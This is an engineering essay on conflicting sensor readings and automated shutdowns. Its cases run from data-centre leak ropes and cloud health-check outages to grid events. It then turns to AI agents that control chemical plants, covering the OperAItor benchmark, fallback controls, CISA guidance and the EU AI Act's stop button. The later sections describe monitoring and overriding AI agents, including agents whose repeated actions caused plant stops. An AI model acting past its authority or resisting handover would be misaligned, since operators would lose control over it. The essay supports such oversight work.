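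A range check can catch some faults in a leak-detection rope. If the rope ends in a resistor of known value, a wet rope shows a lower resistance than a dry, intact one, and a broken rope carries almost no current. False alarms from condensation or coolant that a technician spilled are harder to catch, because the sensor is working correctly.

A dry rope is also weak evidence that there is no leak. Water from a slow leak may evaporate before it reaches the rope. A rope cannot detect coolants that do not conduct electricity, although these are much less dangerous to the electronics. The software that reads the sensors can also fail. The release notes for version 2.1.0 of NVIDIA's management software list a known issue that can prevent proper leak detection on GB300 racks in some configurations.

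The best way to resolve the doubt is to compare the rope with a measurement that works differently, such as the coolant level in the reservoir or the pressure across the pumps. These have errors of their own. Suppose that a cooling loop holds 1,000 litres of water and cools by 5°C overnight. Water near room temperature shrinks by about 0.027% per degree, so the loop loses

1,000 × 5 × 0.00027 ≈ 1.4 litres

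of volume without leaking a drop. A level alarm therefore needs a correction for temperature, and the pressure check needs one for racks that technicians have added or removed.

Berktold and colleagues describe conflicting readings at a US national laboratory, where cheap O-rings leaked outside the servers. The leak detection system never triggered, but the loop slowly lost coolant and staff had to keep topping it up. They found the cause only after a deeper analysis of the plant. The laboratory then replaced the O-rings, moved the leak detection ropes closer to the likely leak points and installed lights under the pipes to make drips visible. Staff had plenty of time to investigate, so leaving the conflict to them was reasonable. However, nobody compared the top-ups with the leak detection readings early on, which software could have done automatically.

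The duration of a leak signal is of limited use in deciding whether to shut equipment down. A sample log in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* shows four leak events marked "large" between December 2025 and January 2026. They cleared after 37 to 108 seconds, and three came from the same tray within three weeks. NVIDIA doesn't give the causes, which could be tests, faulty sensors or small amounts of real coolant. Ignoring signals shorter than two minutes would have suppressed all four, but it would also give a real leak two minutes to spread. It would be safer to power off the tray at once and keep it off until someone had inspected it, particularly after a second alarm.

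### One alarm for a person, two for a halt

To limit the harm from nuisance alarms, Berktold and colleagues suggest using two sensors, such as a spot sensor in a catch tray and a rope sensor on the rack's manifold. The system alerts an operator if one sensor detects liquid and acts automatically if both do.

Either sensor can trigger the alarm (1oo2 voting), but both must detect a leak to trigger the halt (2oo2), so one failed sensor is enough to prevent the automatic response. If the coolant sprays onto the manifold and misses the catch tray, only one sensor detects it, and the rack keeps running unless the operator stops it. The alarm should therefore have a deadline, after which the system shuts down the rack automatically.

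The guide lists four responses to a coolant leak, from alerting an operator, through shutting down the affected electronics and isolating their coolant, to stopping the coolant for every server on the loop. Milder responses may allow the leak to do more damage. Manual intervention avoids unnecessary shutdowns but leaves the equipment wet until someone arrives. Automatic intervention is faster but adds cost, complexity and false alarms. A valve that closes too fast can also send a shock wave through the pipe and rupture it.

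TechTarget's *Balancing automation with human oversight in AI data centers* recommends that people keep control wherever data are incomplete or conflicting. This is good advice for the slowly emptying loop at the laboratory, but poor advice for a tray with liquid near its power connections, because the damage may occur before anyone opens the alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that powering off a healthy tray costs $5,000 in lost work and inspection, and that an unattended leak ruins a tray worth $250,000. Powering off the tray is worthwhile if more than 2% of alarms are real. Suppose also that powering off the rest of the rack costs another $80,000, and that 1 leak in 20 would otherwise spread and destroy $3 million of equipment. Powering off the rest of the rack would then save an average of $150,000 per real leak, so it is worthwhile only if more than 53% of alarms are real. If 30% of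 alarms are real, a single alarm justifies powering off the tray but not the rest of the rack.

### Policies that count the leaks

NVIDIA's software follows a similar logic by counting leaking devices. The manual by NVIDIA (2025) gives these default rules:

| Area | Leaking devices needed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 1 | Power off the device |
| Rack | 3 | Power off the rack, isolate its electricity and close its coolant valves |
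| Row | 5 | Power off at device and rack level |
| Room | 7 | Power off at device and rack level |
| Building | 11 | Power off at device and rack level |

The rules for larger areas apply in addition to those for smaller ones. The manual's table sets the minimum for a rack at 3 devices, but its explanation refers to "more than 3". It is also unclear whether the row, room and building rules stop every rack in the area or only the racks with leaks. Administrators should test both points before they rely on the defaults. In a November blog post, NVIDIA (2026) still describes ready-made policies for the same five areas, based on where the leak is and how many devices it affects.

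Administrators can also set a minimum severity, a grace period before the response and a correlation window, within which separate alarms count together. By default, a new rule has a five-minute correlation window and no grace period.

Counting alarms works well against independent sensor faults. Suppose that each of a rack's 27 trays gives a false alarm once every two years. The rack then has about 13 false alarms a year, but the chance that two other trays also give false alarms within five minutes of any one of them is less than 1 in 100 million. Three alarms in one rack within five minutes are therefore very strong evidence of either a real leak or a shared fault.

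The building rule is vulnerable to a shared fault, as the voting transmitters were. In a building with 1,000 such racks, or 27,000 trays, a software update that made 1 tray in 1,000 falsely report a leak would produce 27 alarms, more than twice the number the rule requires. That number is also fixed regardless of the building's size. Eleven trays are 4% of the trays in a building with 10 racks, but only 0.04% in one with 1,000.

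The location of the alarms can help to distinguish a real leak from a software fault. Coolant from a broken pipe reaches neighbouring trays and those below them. Alarms spread evenly across a building within seconds of an update look much more like a software fault. Before automatically halting more than one rack, a large site could therefore require that the alarms be close together or that pressure or reservoir level has also fallen.

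### When the health check is what failed

Cloud services use software monitors similar to those that check coolant. A load balancer, which distributes requests among many servers, regularly sends each server a test request called a health check. It stops sending customers' requests to servers that fail the check.

Without these checks, one broken server can do a surprising amount of harm. Cui, in *Amazon Builders' Library in focus 6 implementing health checks*, summarises an Amazon engineer's explanation. Many load balancers favour the server with the fewest unfinished requests, and a server that fails every request quickly never has many. Suppose that nine healthy servers take 100 milliseconds to answer and a broken tenth returns an error in 5. If the balancer keeps the same number of requests open on each, the broken server handles 20 requests for every one that a healthy server handles,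 or

20 ÷ (20 + 9) ≈ 69%

of the total.

There is good reason to remove a failing server at once. But a failed check may also mean that the checking system is overloaded, that the network between it and the server is faulty, or that the server is too new to have a working connection. In each case the server can be healthy, and removing it shifts its work to the other servers.

Besides sending test requests, some load balancers run passive checks, which provide a second reading by observing how servers respond to customers' connections. According to AWS's *Health checks for Network Load Balancer target groups*, passive checks can detect an unhealthy server before the regular test does. If a server fails its test requests while answering customers normally, the fault is more likely to be in the test than in the server.

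### AWS, October 2025: removing servers that worked

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to an automatic system that updated the DNS addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DNS converts names into the numbers that computers use to reach each other.

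Three copies of an updating program ran in parallel. Each checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it started. One copy was delayed so long that its check was out of date by the time it reached the database's main address, and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as part of a routine clean-up. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time this removed every address for the database in the region, and the automation could not repair the empty record. Repeating the check at the moment of writing would have eliminated most of the time in which it could go out of date.

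Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but by then a second system was failing. AWS manages its physical servers through leases, which it has to renew every few minutes using the database. As the leases expired, the system stopped treating the servers as available for new work and reported "insufficient capacity", although the machines were fine. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running because an expired lease did not stop them. This was a sensible fallback, since shutting down every machine without a valid lease would have caused a far larger outage.

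The renewals then piled up faster than the system could complete them. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system from 4:14 a.m., and they had restored all the leases by 5:28. That left a backlog of network settings, so newly started machines came into service before their network connections worked.

The health-check system tested load balancers through these half-connected machines, so healthy equipment failed one check and passed the next. The system removed equipment from DNS when it failed a check and restored it when it passed. These repeated changes increased the load on the health-check system and slowed it down. Its late results then triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole availability zone (a separate group of data centres within the region) out of service for a load balancer.

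Losing a zone is harmless only if the others have enough spare capacity to take over its load. Suppose an application runs in three zones, each at 60% of its capacity. If one fails, the remaining two run at 90%. If two fail, the load on the last one is 180% of its capacity, and most customers notice.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy equipment back into service and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after the underlying systems had recovered. This was a bypass in the sense used earlier, and a good one, since the engineers knew the monitor was faulty and restored the protection within five hours. But they took 2 hours and 44 minutes after detection to decide this.

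From 7:04 a.m. the same day, the failed health checks caused AWS to terminate some of the machines behind Lambda, its service for running short programs. AWS was still having trouble starting new machines, so it could not replace them quickly. Terminating a server may not be easy to reverse, unlike taking it out of rotation.

The second concerned the website where customers report problems. Its designers had set it to let customers through if the system that supplied account details did not answer successfully. But that system returned invalid answers, and the website locked legitimate customers out. The false air data on Qantas 72 got through in a similar way, because the faulty unit marked it as valid.

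AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. It also disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

### Meta, October 2021: every site withdrew at once

Facebook, now Meta, had a simpler failure on 4 October 2021. The company runs small sites around the world whose DNS servers supply the addresses of its services. These sites use BGP, the protocol through which networks announce the addresses they can reach. According to Facebook (2021), a site withdraws its announcement if it cannot reach the company's data centres, because this suggests that its own connection is unhealthy.

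This rule works well when one site has a broken cable, because users' requests go to another site and nobody notices. But that day a command issued during maintenance disconnected the entire backbone, the private network that links the data centres. None of the sites could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody on the internet could reach them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* reports that, to outsiders, it looked as if someone had pulled the cables from the data centres all at once.

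Each site's reading was correct, but the designers misinterpreted it. When a site cannot reach the data centres, either the site or the data centres may be isolated. The site cannot determine which by testing its own connection more carefully. It would need data on whether the other sites had the same problem.

The withdrawal caused only part of the outage, because with the backbone down, users could not have reached the services even if DNS had kept working. But the loss of DNS also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would normally have used for repairs, and it took about six hours to restore the services. A simple improvement would be to exempt a few sites from the rule, so that they keep answering with the last addresses they had.

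### Limiting what automation can remove

Operators use three main safeguards against faulty health checks: keeping the last good state, capping the share of capacity that automation may remove, and ignoring the checks when nearly every server seems to fail.

A system that keeps its last good state carries on unchanged when information is missing, as AWS's running virtual machines did when their leases expired. This works well for things that change slowly, such as addresses, but badly for things that break suddenly, such as servers, because traffic keeps flowing to them after they fail. The saved state therefore needs an age limit, and the display should show its age.

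Suppose a service has 100 servers, each able to answer 100 requests a second, and customers send 7,000 requests a second. A cap allows automation to remove at most 20 servers.

| Checks report | Actual condition | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failed | All 5 are broken | 95 servers at 74% load | 95 servers at 74% load |
| 40 failed | All 40 work | 60 servers at 117% load | 80 servers at 88% load |
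| 40 failed | All 40 are broken | 60 servers at 117% load | 80 servers, 20 of them broken, so 25% of requests fail |
| 100 failed | All 100 work | No service | 80 servers at 88% load |

The cap does not change how ordinary failures are handled, but when 40 checks fail falsely, it keeps the remaining servers from being overloaded. Without it, those servers would respond slowly, fail their own checks and be removed from service too, until none remained.

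The cap reduces the number of requests answered only when the 40 servers really are broken. The 60 working servers then answer 5,250 requests a second, whereas without the cap they could answer up to 6,000. The difference is 11% of the demand, which seems an acceptable loss for avoiding a collapse. The actual loss is usually smaller, because servers at 117% load rarely keep answering at full speed. However, if customers' software immediately repeats every failed request until it succeeds, the working servers reach 117% load even with the cap.

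Forty simultaneous server failures almost certainly have a shared cause. If each server is broken 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finding 20 or more broken together is about 2 in 100 billion billion. The shared cause could be a bad software release on the servers or a fault in the checks. Automation cannot easily determine which, so it should alert an engineer immediately when it reaches the cap.

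The cap on how many servers automation can remove should depend on spare capacity. For example, a pool has 100 servers that can each handle 100 requests a second, and the operator wants none above 90% load. At 7,000 requests a second the pool needs 78 servers, so automation can remove 22. At a peak of 8,500 it needs 95, so automation can remove only 5. A fixed 20% cap would let automation remove 20 servers at that peak, putting the remaining 80 at 106% load.

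All systems that can remove servers also need to share one count of removed servers. If the load balancer may remove 20 servers and a separate repair program may terminate another 20, the real cap is 40. Limiting only the rate of removal isn't enough, since a program that may remove 20 servers an hour can empty a 100-server service in five hours.

The third remedy is to ignore the health checks when too many servers fail them. AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups* describes a load balancer that "fails open", sending requests to all its servers when every one of them fails its checks. If the checks are wrong, the service continues, and if they are right, there was no working server to protect. But if only 99 of the 100 servers fail their checks, the load balancer does not fail open, and the last server would receive all 7,000 requests. It is therefore safer to ignore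 the checks much sooner, for example when half the servers fail them.

NVIDIA's leak policies do the opposite, stopping more equipment as more alarms arrive. Both approaches can be right because the consequences of stopping differ. Cutting the power puts a leaking rack in a safe state, and waiting may destroy it, so it makes sense to stop when alarms share a cause. A service with no servers is already in the worst condition it can reach, so a shared cause is a reason to doubt the checks before removing servers. A cap could still be added to the leak policies. A site might let them stop one row automatically but require an engineer's decision, with a short deadline, before they stop a whole building.

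### Northern Virginia, July 2024: data centres leave the grid

Data centres also monitor the electricity they buy, and a halt based on those readings affects people outside the building. On the evening of 10 July 2024, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Northern Virginia within a minute and a half. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a review of the event in January 2025.

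A surge arrester, which protects equipment from lightning, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Protective relays disconnected the line, then reconnected it several times, which is standard practice because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, disappear by themselves. This one did not, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds, so it was low for less than half a second in total.

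A data centre can survive such voltage dips because batteries supply its computers until the voltage recovers. But NERC found that some battery systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the data centre to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. Six dips in 82 seconds always include three within a minute, which is enough to trigger this switch.

Each setting is reasonable on its own. Three dips in a minute may well be the start of a longer failure, and a data centre is safe running on its own generators. Reconnecting a line repeatedly usually restores it quickly. With both settings in place, one broken component led to the loss of a load as large as the output of a big nuclear reactor. If the line had reconnected only once, there would have been two dips, too few to trigger the switch to generators.

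Both sides' readings were correct, although they seemed to conflict. The supply to the data centres was failing, while the relays had isolated the fault and the rest of the network was healthy.

Grids must balance supply and demand continuously, so a sudden loss of load raises the frequency and the voltage. The frequency rose only slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz, but the voltage reached about 107% of normal, and operators had to disconnect voltage-supporting capacitors to lower it. Nobody lost power. The event was still a warning, because grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but much less for the loss of so many customers at once. In Spain nine months later, solar and wind plants that disconnected to protect themselves pushed the voltage up in the same way, with far worse results.

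### Asking large loads to stay connected

The remedies for faulty health checks would help here too. A data centre could keep the last good state by running on its batteries during each dip and returning to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Data centre operators could use different counts or delays at different sites so that the sites do not all disconnect together. But no single company controls all the data centres in a region, so nobody can cap disconnections across them as AWS can across its own load balancers. A grid operator has to divide the total load it can safely lose among its customers and write each customer's share into their connection terms.

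In September 2025 NERC sent grid companies an alert with recommendations on how to study, connect, test and operate large loads. The alert required the companies to report what they were doing about the recommendations, but did not require them to adopt any. NERC sent it to grid companies rather than data centres because its standards did not then cover large customers directly.

Texas went further in one respect with Senate Bill 6, a state law of June 2025. It requires customers that demand 75 megawatts or more and connect after the end of 2025 to have equipment that allows the grid to disconnect them in an emergency. The requirement is meant for electricity shortages, when large customers must disconnect on request, unlike in Northern Virginia, where they had to stay connected. Complete connection terms must cover both situations and specify which takes priority if a voltage dip occurs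 during a shortage.

The terms should specify how low the voltage may dip, and for how long, before a data centre may disconnect from the grid. They should also cover repeated dips, since a site that tolerates a single dip may still disconnect after the third. Engineers can test a site's response by replaying the recorded voltages from July 2024 into the battery system's controls.

The rate at which data centres return to the grid also needs a limit. If 1,500 megawatts of demand came back in one second, frequency and voltage would drop suddenly, and the low voltage could send some data centres straight back to their batteries. If the grid operator allowed 50 megawatts to return each minute, the last data centre would be back after half an hour. A site with working generators can wait that long if it has enough fuel.

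## Limits for AI agents that run plants and data centres

An AI agent combines a language model, which reads and writes text, with software tools that let it act. In a plant, it might change a controller's target or start a pump. In a data centre, it might adjust the cooling or move work between servers. A trip takes one fixed action, but an agent chooses among many and may carry out several in a row. A designer who wants it to halt when readings conflict must therefore specify exactly what should stop.

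### Three meanings of "halt"

"The agent halts" can mean that the agent stops sending commands, that a person or the ordinary controls take over, or that the plant shuts down. The difference matters most when the agent is partway through a change.

Suppose an agent is raising production on the example vessel. It sets the valves directly, with the ordinary pressure controller switched off. It has opened the feed valve from 40% to 50% and is about to open the outlet to match. At that moment transmitters A and B start to disagree, and a monitor halts the agent. More now flows in than out. If the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute from 9.8 bar, it reaches the limit in

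(12 − 9.8) ÷ 0.2 = 11 minutes

| Meaning of "halt" | Effect on the vessel | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops sending commands | The feed valve stays at 50% | The pressure reaches 12 bar in 11 minutes |
| The ordinary controller takes over | The outlet opens until the pressure is back at 9.8 bar | If the controller reads A and A has frozen, the outlet doesn't move |
| The vessel shuts down | Springs close the feed valve and open the vent | The halt and restart cost $200,000 |

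Stopping only the agent is the worst of the three options here, even though it sounds cautious. A data centre has the same problem if an agent takes 20 servers out of service for an update and halts before it puts them back.

Designers can avoid many half-finished changes by letting the agent set targets instead of valve positions. If the agent sets the pressure controller's target to 9.5 bar and then stops, the controller keeps adjusting the valves to meet that target. A change to several targets can still stop halfway, so the control system should save the old settings first and be able to restore them.

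The agent's commands can also expire unless it renews them, like the leases on AWS's servers. But if the agent had cut the feed because of a real fault, restoring the old setting when the command expires would bring the hazard back. On the vessel, a command that raises the feed or the pressure should therefore expire, while one that lowers them should stay in force until a person cancels it. For the oil flow in a furnace, the rule would be reversed.

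### OperAItor: twenty faults, with and without an agent

Vyas and Mercangöz, of Imperial College London, tested agents on a simulated plant called OperAItor. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column then separates out the acetone. The plant has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and five pumps, each with a spare. It also has 11 protective interlocks, which override all other commands when a measurement passes a limit. Six of the interlocks stop the plant.

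The agent can change a controller's target within a permitted range, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, or operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. It cannot set valve positions, change the trip limits, or bypass an interlock.

Doing nothing is a poor default on this plant. Of the 20 fault scenarios, ten with one fault and ten with two or three, 18 ended in a plant stop when there was no agent. The question was whether an agent would do better, and whether something should check its proposals first. The researchers tried four kinds of check:

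- **A second language model.** Another call to the same model judges whether the proposal is sensible.
- **A simulation.** A copy of the plant predicts the effects over the next 30 minutes.
- **Fixed rules.** The agent must cite evidence from a trusted log, name the hazard, have the authority to act and follow the procedure. Its own diagnosis does not count as evidence.
- **Fixed rules and a simulation.** The proposal has to pass both.

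The agent had up to four attempts. If no proposal passed, the plant usually got no new command and kept running under its ordinary controls and interlocks. The simulation could still apply the best proposal if it improved on doing nothing.

| Model | No check | Second model | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 stops | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
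| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

For the three more capable models, using an agent affected the number of stops far more than checking the agent did. These models cut the stops from 18 to 7 without any check, and adding checks changed that number by at most two. Each scenario was run only once, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

The checks mattered for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Fixed rules reduced its stops from 13 to 7, and most of the improvement probably came from the four scenarios where a single pump failed. In those scenarios, the unchecked agent did nothing, while the agent with fixed rules started the spare within two and a half minutes, so the rules apparently didn't help by blocking bad actions. The researchers suggest that the form the agent had to fill in may have guided it towards a usable command, although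 the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the rules.

The second language model made the smallest model's results worse. As a check, it has the same weakness as a second transmitter of the same make on the same pipe, because both model calls may make the same mistake.

### When acting again makes things worse

GPT-5 nano was also tested in an earlier round, where it could act every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted. It stopped the plant in 9 scenarios when unchecked, in 11 with a second model as judge, and in 5 with the simulation or the fixed rules. The rounds differed in other ways, including how the system diagnosed faults, so comparing them doesn't prove that frequent action is harmful, but two of the runs show how it can be.

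In one case, a drum that supplies the column was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the target for the drum's level, so the plant drew even more liquid out of it. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. In the other case, a vent was partly blocked, and the agent kept cutting the feed rate and changing the pressure target. The plant stopped roughly 50 minutes after the simulator had removed the fault, because the agent's own changes had caused the drum to run low.

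More information did not reliably help. The researchers picked six scenarios in which GPT-5 nano had failed, then gave it and a larger model extra descriptions of the plant. In several trials, both models kept proposing to draw more liquid from a drum that was already draining. Two simple protections against this are to limit how often an agent may act on the same fault and to require it to hand over to an operator if its last action did not have the effect it predicted.

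In four of the 20 scenarios the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. A combination might have worked. Otherwise the right response was to act early, either by asking for help or by shutting down in an orderly way. Without intervention, the plant stopped 9 to 13 minutes after these faults began. An operator in the control room had about 10 minutes under the vessel's time budget, so an agent that used five of them on its own attempts would leave the operator too little time.

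### A sensor that reads 1.2 bar low

One of the scenarios is a conflict between readings of the kind this decision turns on. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and its pressure controller works by letting hydrogen out through a vent. The simulator makes the controller's sensor read 1.2 bar too low, so the controller receives 1.8 bar and closes the vent to bring the pressure up. It is satisfied when the sensor reads 3.0 bar, at which point the true pressure would be

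3.0 + 1.2 = 4.2 bar

The pressure does not settle there, because an interlock at 4.0 bar switches off the heating and opens the vent fully. Another at 4.35 bar would stop the plant. With the sensor left faulty and no agent, the plant stopped a little over three hours after the fault began, because of a high liquid level at the bottom of the column rather than high pressure. With the heating off, less isopropanol probably reacted and more of it collected there.

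Three hours is ample time to consult someone. In a separate test, the plant's statistical monitor detected this fault within a minute, because the pressure reading no longer fitted the other measurements. Identifying the cause was harder. A simple rule-based diagnosis was right on its first guess in 14 of the 20 scenarios, and GPT-5 nano in 15. The faults they confused included a low pressure reading and a restricted vent, because the two look similar early on. The top three guesses always included at least one correct fault.

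The agent can set the pressure target to 2.5 bar, the lowest it is allowed, without knowing which guess is right. If the sensor reads 1.2 bar low, the true pressure will be 3.7 bar, which is below the interlock. If the sensor is correct, the reactor will run at 2.5 bar, which is still within the permitted range. Either way, the plant can keep running while a technician tests the sensor. The same reasoning supports cutting the vessel's feed before deciding between A and B. A good first question for any agent with conflicting evidence is which action is acceptable under both explanations.

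### What the simulation leaves out

OperAItor's interlocks use the true temperature, pressure and level, even when the plant's sensors are wrong. In a real plant, interlocks also depend on sensors. If the pressure interlocks shared the faulty sensor, which reads 1.2 bar low, they would receive 3.0 bar when the true pressure was 4.2 bar, and the interlock set at 4.0 bar would not act until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the hardest conflicts, in which the interlocks themselves may be acting on a wrong reading.

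The number of stops mostly measures lost production, because a stop usually means that the protection worked. The researchers charge $20,000 for each stop, but no agent could cause a missed trip through a bad sensor, so the results contain no estimate of that risk.

The simulation also pauses while the agent works, so the agent's response time doesn't affect the result. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column failed, the plant stopped 414 seconds later. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took an average of 405 seconds per decision on the researchers' hardware. On a running plant, that would leave 9 seconds for the spare pump to start and refill the column. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules took 28 seconds, which is fast enough. Faster hardware would help, but designers should still measure the agent's slowest responses and include them in the time budget, as they would for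 an operator.

The faults were also temporary. The simulator removed each one 10 minutes after the plant would otherwise have stopped, or after 30 minutes if it would not have stopped, so an agent only had to keep the plant going until then. The simulation that checked proposals matched the plant exactly, which no simulation of a real plant does. All four models were small, so a larger model might do better, though it would probably take longer to answer.

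An agent that cannot bypass the interlocks can still make a plant less safe by triggering them more often, as operators do when they rely on a trip for routine work. With one real overpressure every ten years and a trip that fails 1 time in 100, the vessel has an unstopped overpressure once in 1,000 years. If the agent's mistakes cause one more overpressure every year, the rate becomes

(0.1 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.011 a year

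or once in about 90 years. The plant should therefore count how often the interlocks act with the agent switched on and off.

### Other agents and what they fall back on

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) gave agents a time limit for finding a recovery plan. The agent proposes a plan and a simulation tests it. If no plan passes in time, a safety system with fixed rules takes control. They tested this on two simulated processes, a set of mixing tanks and a reactor with a cooling jacket, using two small OpenAI models.

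| Process | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | 60 of 60 runs succeeded | 51 of 60 |
| Reactor | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The totals for the tanks seem to include ten runs without a fault, since the five listed faults had ten runs each. On the faults alone, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50 runs. It handled a faulty sensor correctly in only 6 of 10 runs. In the other four, it planned to route liquid through a bypass although the normal route still worked. The part of the system that sets the valves then carried out this plan correctly, so checking that commands match the plan would not have caught the error.

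For the reactor, the study counts a handover to the fixed rules as a failure, even if the plant kept running safely. That makes sense for measuring how capable the agents are, but less sense for deciding whether to trust one, because an agent that hands over when it has no good plan has done the right thing. Rewarding an agent only for successful recoveries might discourage such handovers.

The monitoring system also gave the agents the location of the fault, which nobody knows when A and B disagree. Vyas and colleagues conclude that checks and repeated attempts cannot make up for a missing or wrong diagnosis, and that a simulation can only test plans against faults someone has already modelled.

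*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an older design in which the agent hands over to a conservative fixed policy or a human operator when its attempts run out. In a test of direct control on a small laboratory kit with two heaters, the language model did about as well as a conventional controller. Since the conventional controller is faster and easier to test, this is a reason to leave continuous control to it and to use agents for unusual faults.

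### Google's cooling system: a fallback that already worked

The best-known early example of AI control in a data centre is a cooling system built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which did not use a language model. In 2016 the system recommended cooling settings to operators, and by 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict which settings would use the least energy within the safety limits. It discarded settings whose effects it could not predict confidently, and the local control system checked the rest again before applying them. Operators could switch it off at any time, which returned control to the site's ordinary rules.

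DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%. These savings are also roughly what a fallback costs, since the ordinary rules had cooled the buildings for years and could do so again. Suppose a site needs 10 megawatts for cooling under those rules and 7 under AI control, and electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour. An hour on the ordinary rules costs

3 × $60 = $180

If an overheated server hall would cost $1 million, falling back to ordinary controls is worthwhile whenever the chance that the AI is about to overheat it exceeds about 1 in 5,600, so even slight doubt can justify handing over. The same threshold doesn't suit an agent that is keeping a faulty plant running, because handing over can itself stop the plant. In OperAItor, the ordinary controls led to a stop in 18 of 20 scenarios.

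The fallback also has to keep working. If the AI runs the cooling for three years without a break, the operators may not notice that a pump has changed and the ordinary rules no longer suit it. Running on those rules for a few hours each month would test them and give the operators practice.

### What the official guidance allows

Plants use AI more cautiously than the experiments might suggest. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), plants typically use predictive models in the layers that run the equipment, for example to detect a failing machine, and language models in the business networks above them, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The guidance does not count installations, and some plants may have gone further since it was published.

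CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the guidance in December 2025 with its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries. The guidance is voluntary. In it, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because the models are not reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information.

For other decisions, CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision. Every process that uses AI should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should also set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum level of AI performance.

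By this standard, agents like those in OperAItor would mostly advise operators, at least at first, which is reasonable because nobody has yet shown how they perform in real time. But human approval is not enough by itself. If an agent proposes an action every five minutes and an operator has to approve each one, the operator gets 288 requests a day, nearly twice the number of alarms the guides consider acceptable, and would probably soon approve them without looking. It is better to require approval only for actions that could raise the risk or that rely on a disputed reading.

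The guidance does not suggest numbers for the thresholds, so each plant has to choose its own. If a plant returns control to the ordinary system after the checks reject three proposals in a row, a healthy agent that makes a proposal every five minutes and fails the checks 10% of the time at random would be switched off by chance about every four days. With a threshold of four rejections, this would happen about every 39 days. The right threshold also depends on how strict the checks are. In OperAItor's first round, the simulation accepted GPT-5 nano's first proposal in only 3% of decisions, so a threshold of three rejections would probably have switched the agent off almost every time.

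Some triggers need no statistical test. The ordinary system should take over if the agent misses its deadline, its data are too old, or it acts on a reading that another instrument contradicts. CISA recommends teaching staff to compare AI output with other sources, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. It also recommends that the plant's safety procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

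### The stop button in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has a binding rule on stopping AI systems that it classes as high-risk, though the rule does not apply yet. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override it and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias.

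The article does not define a safe state or say whether it means the state of the software or of the equipment. A button that ends the agent's program while the vessel's feed valve is at 50% stops the software but leaves the pressure rising. The sensible reading is that the button must leave the vessel safe as well, so pressing it should at least return control to the ordinary controller. A separate button should shut down the vessel, since an operator may distrust the agent without wanting a shutdown that costs $200,000.

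Article 14 gives people the power to stop the system. It does not require the system to halt by itself when readings conflict, or specify what should happen if nobody stops it. An agent could meet the requirement and still keep running through a conflict because the only operator on the night shift was busy elsewhere.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

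The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the main grounds for classing an AI system as high-risk. A system that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically if its failure would not endanger health or safety. An agent that saves energy in a data centre might therefore fall outside the rules if an independent system prevents overheating. The act's list of critical infrastructure includes digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not name chemical plants, so the vessel's agent might not be covered either, though its designer should still provide a safe way to stop it.

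### An authority table for one agent

Before an agent starts work, its designer can write down what it may do in each kind of conflict. The table below does this for an agent that sets the vessel's feed rate and pressure target. The agent may lower the risk by itself but needs a person's approval to raise it.

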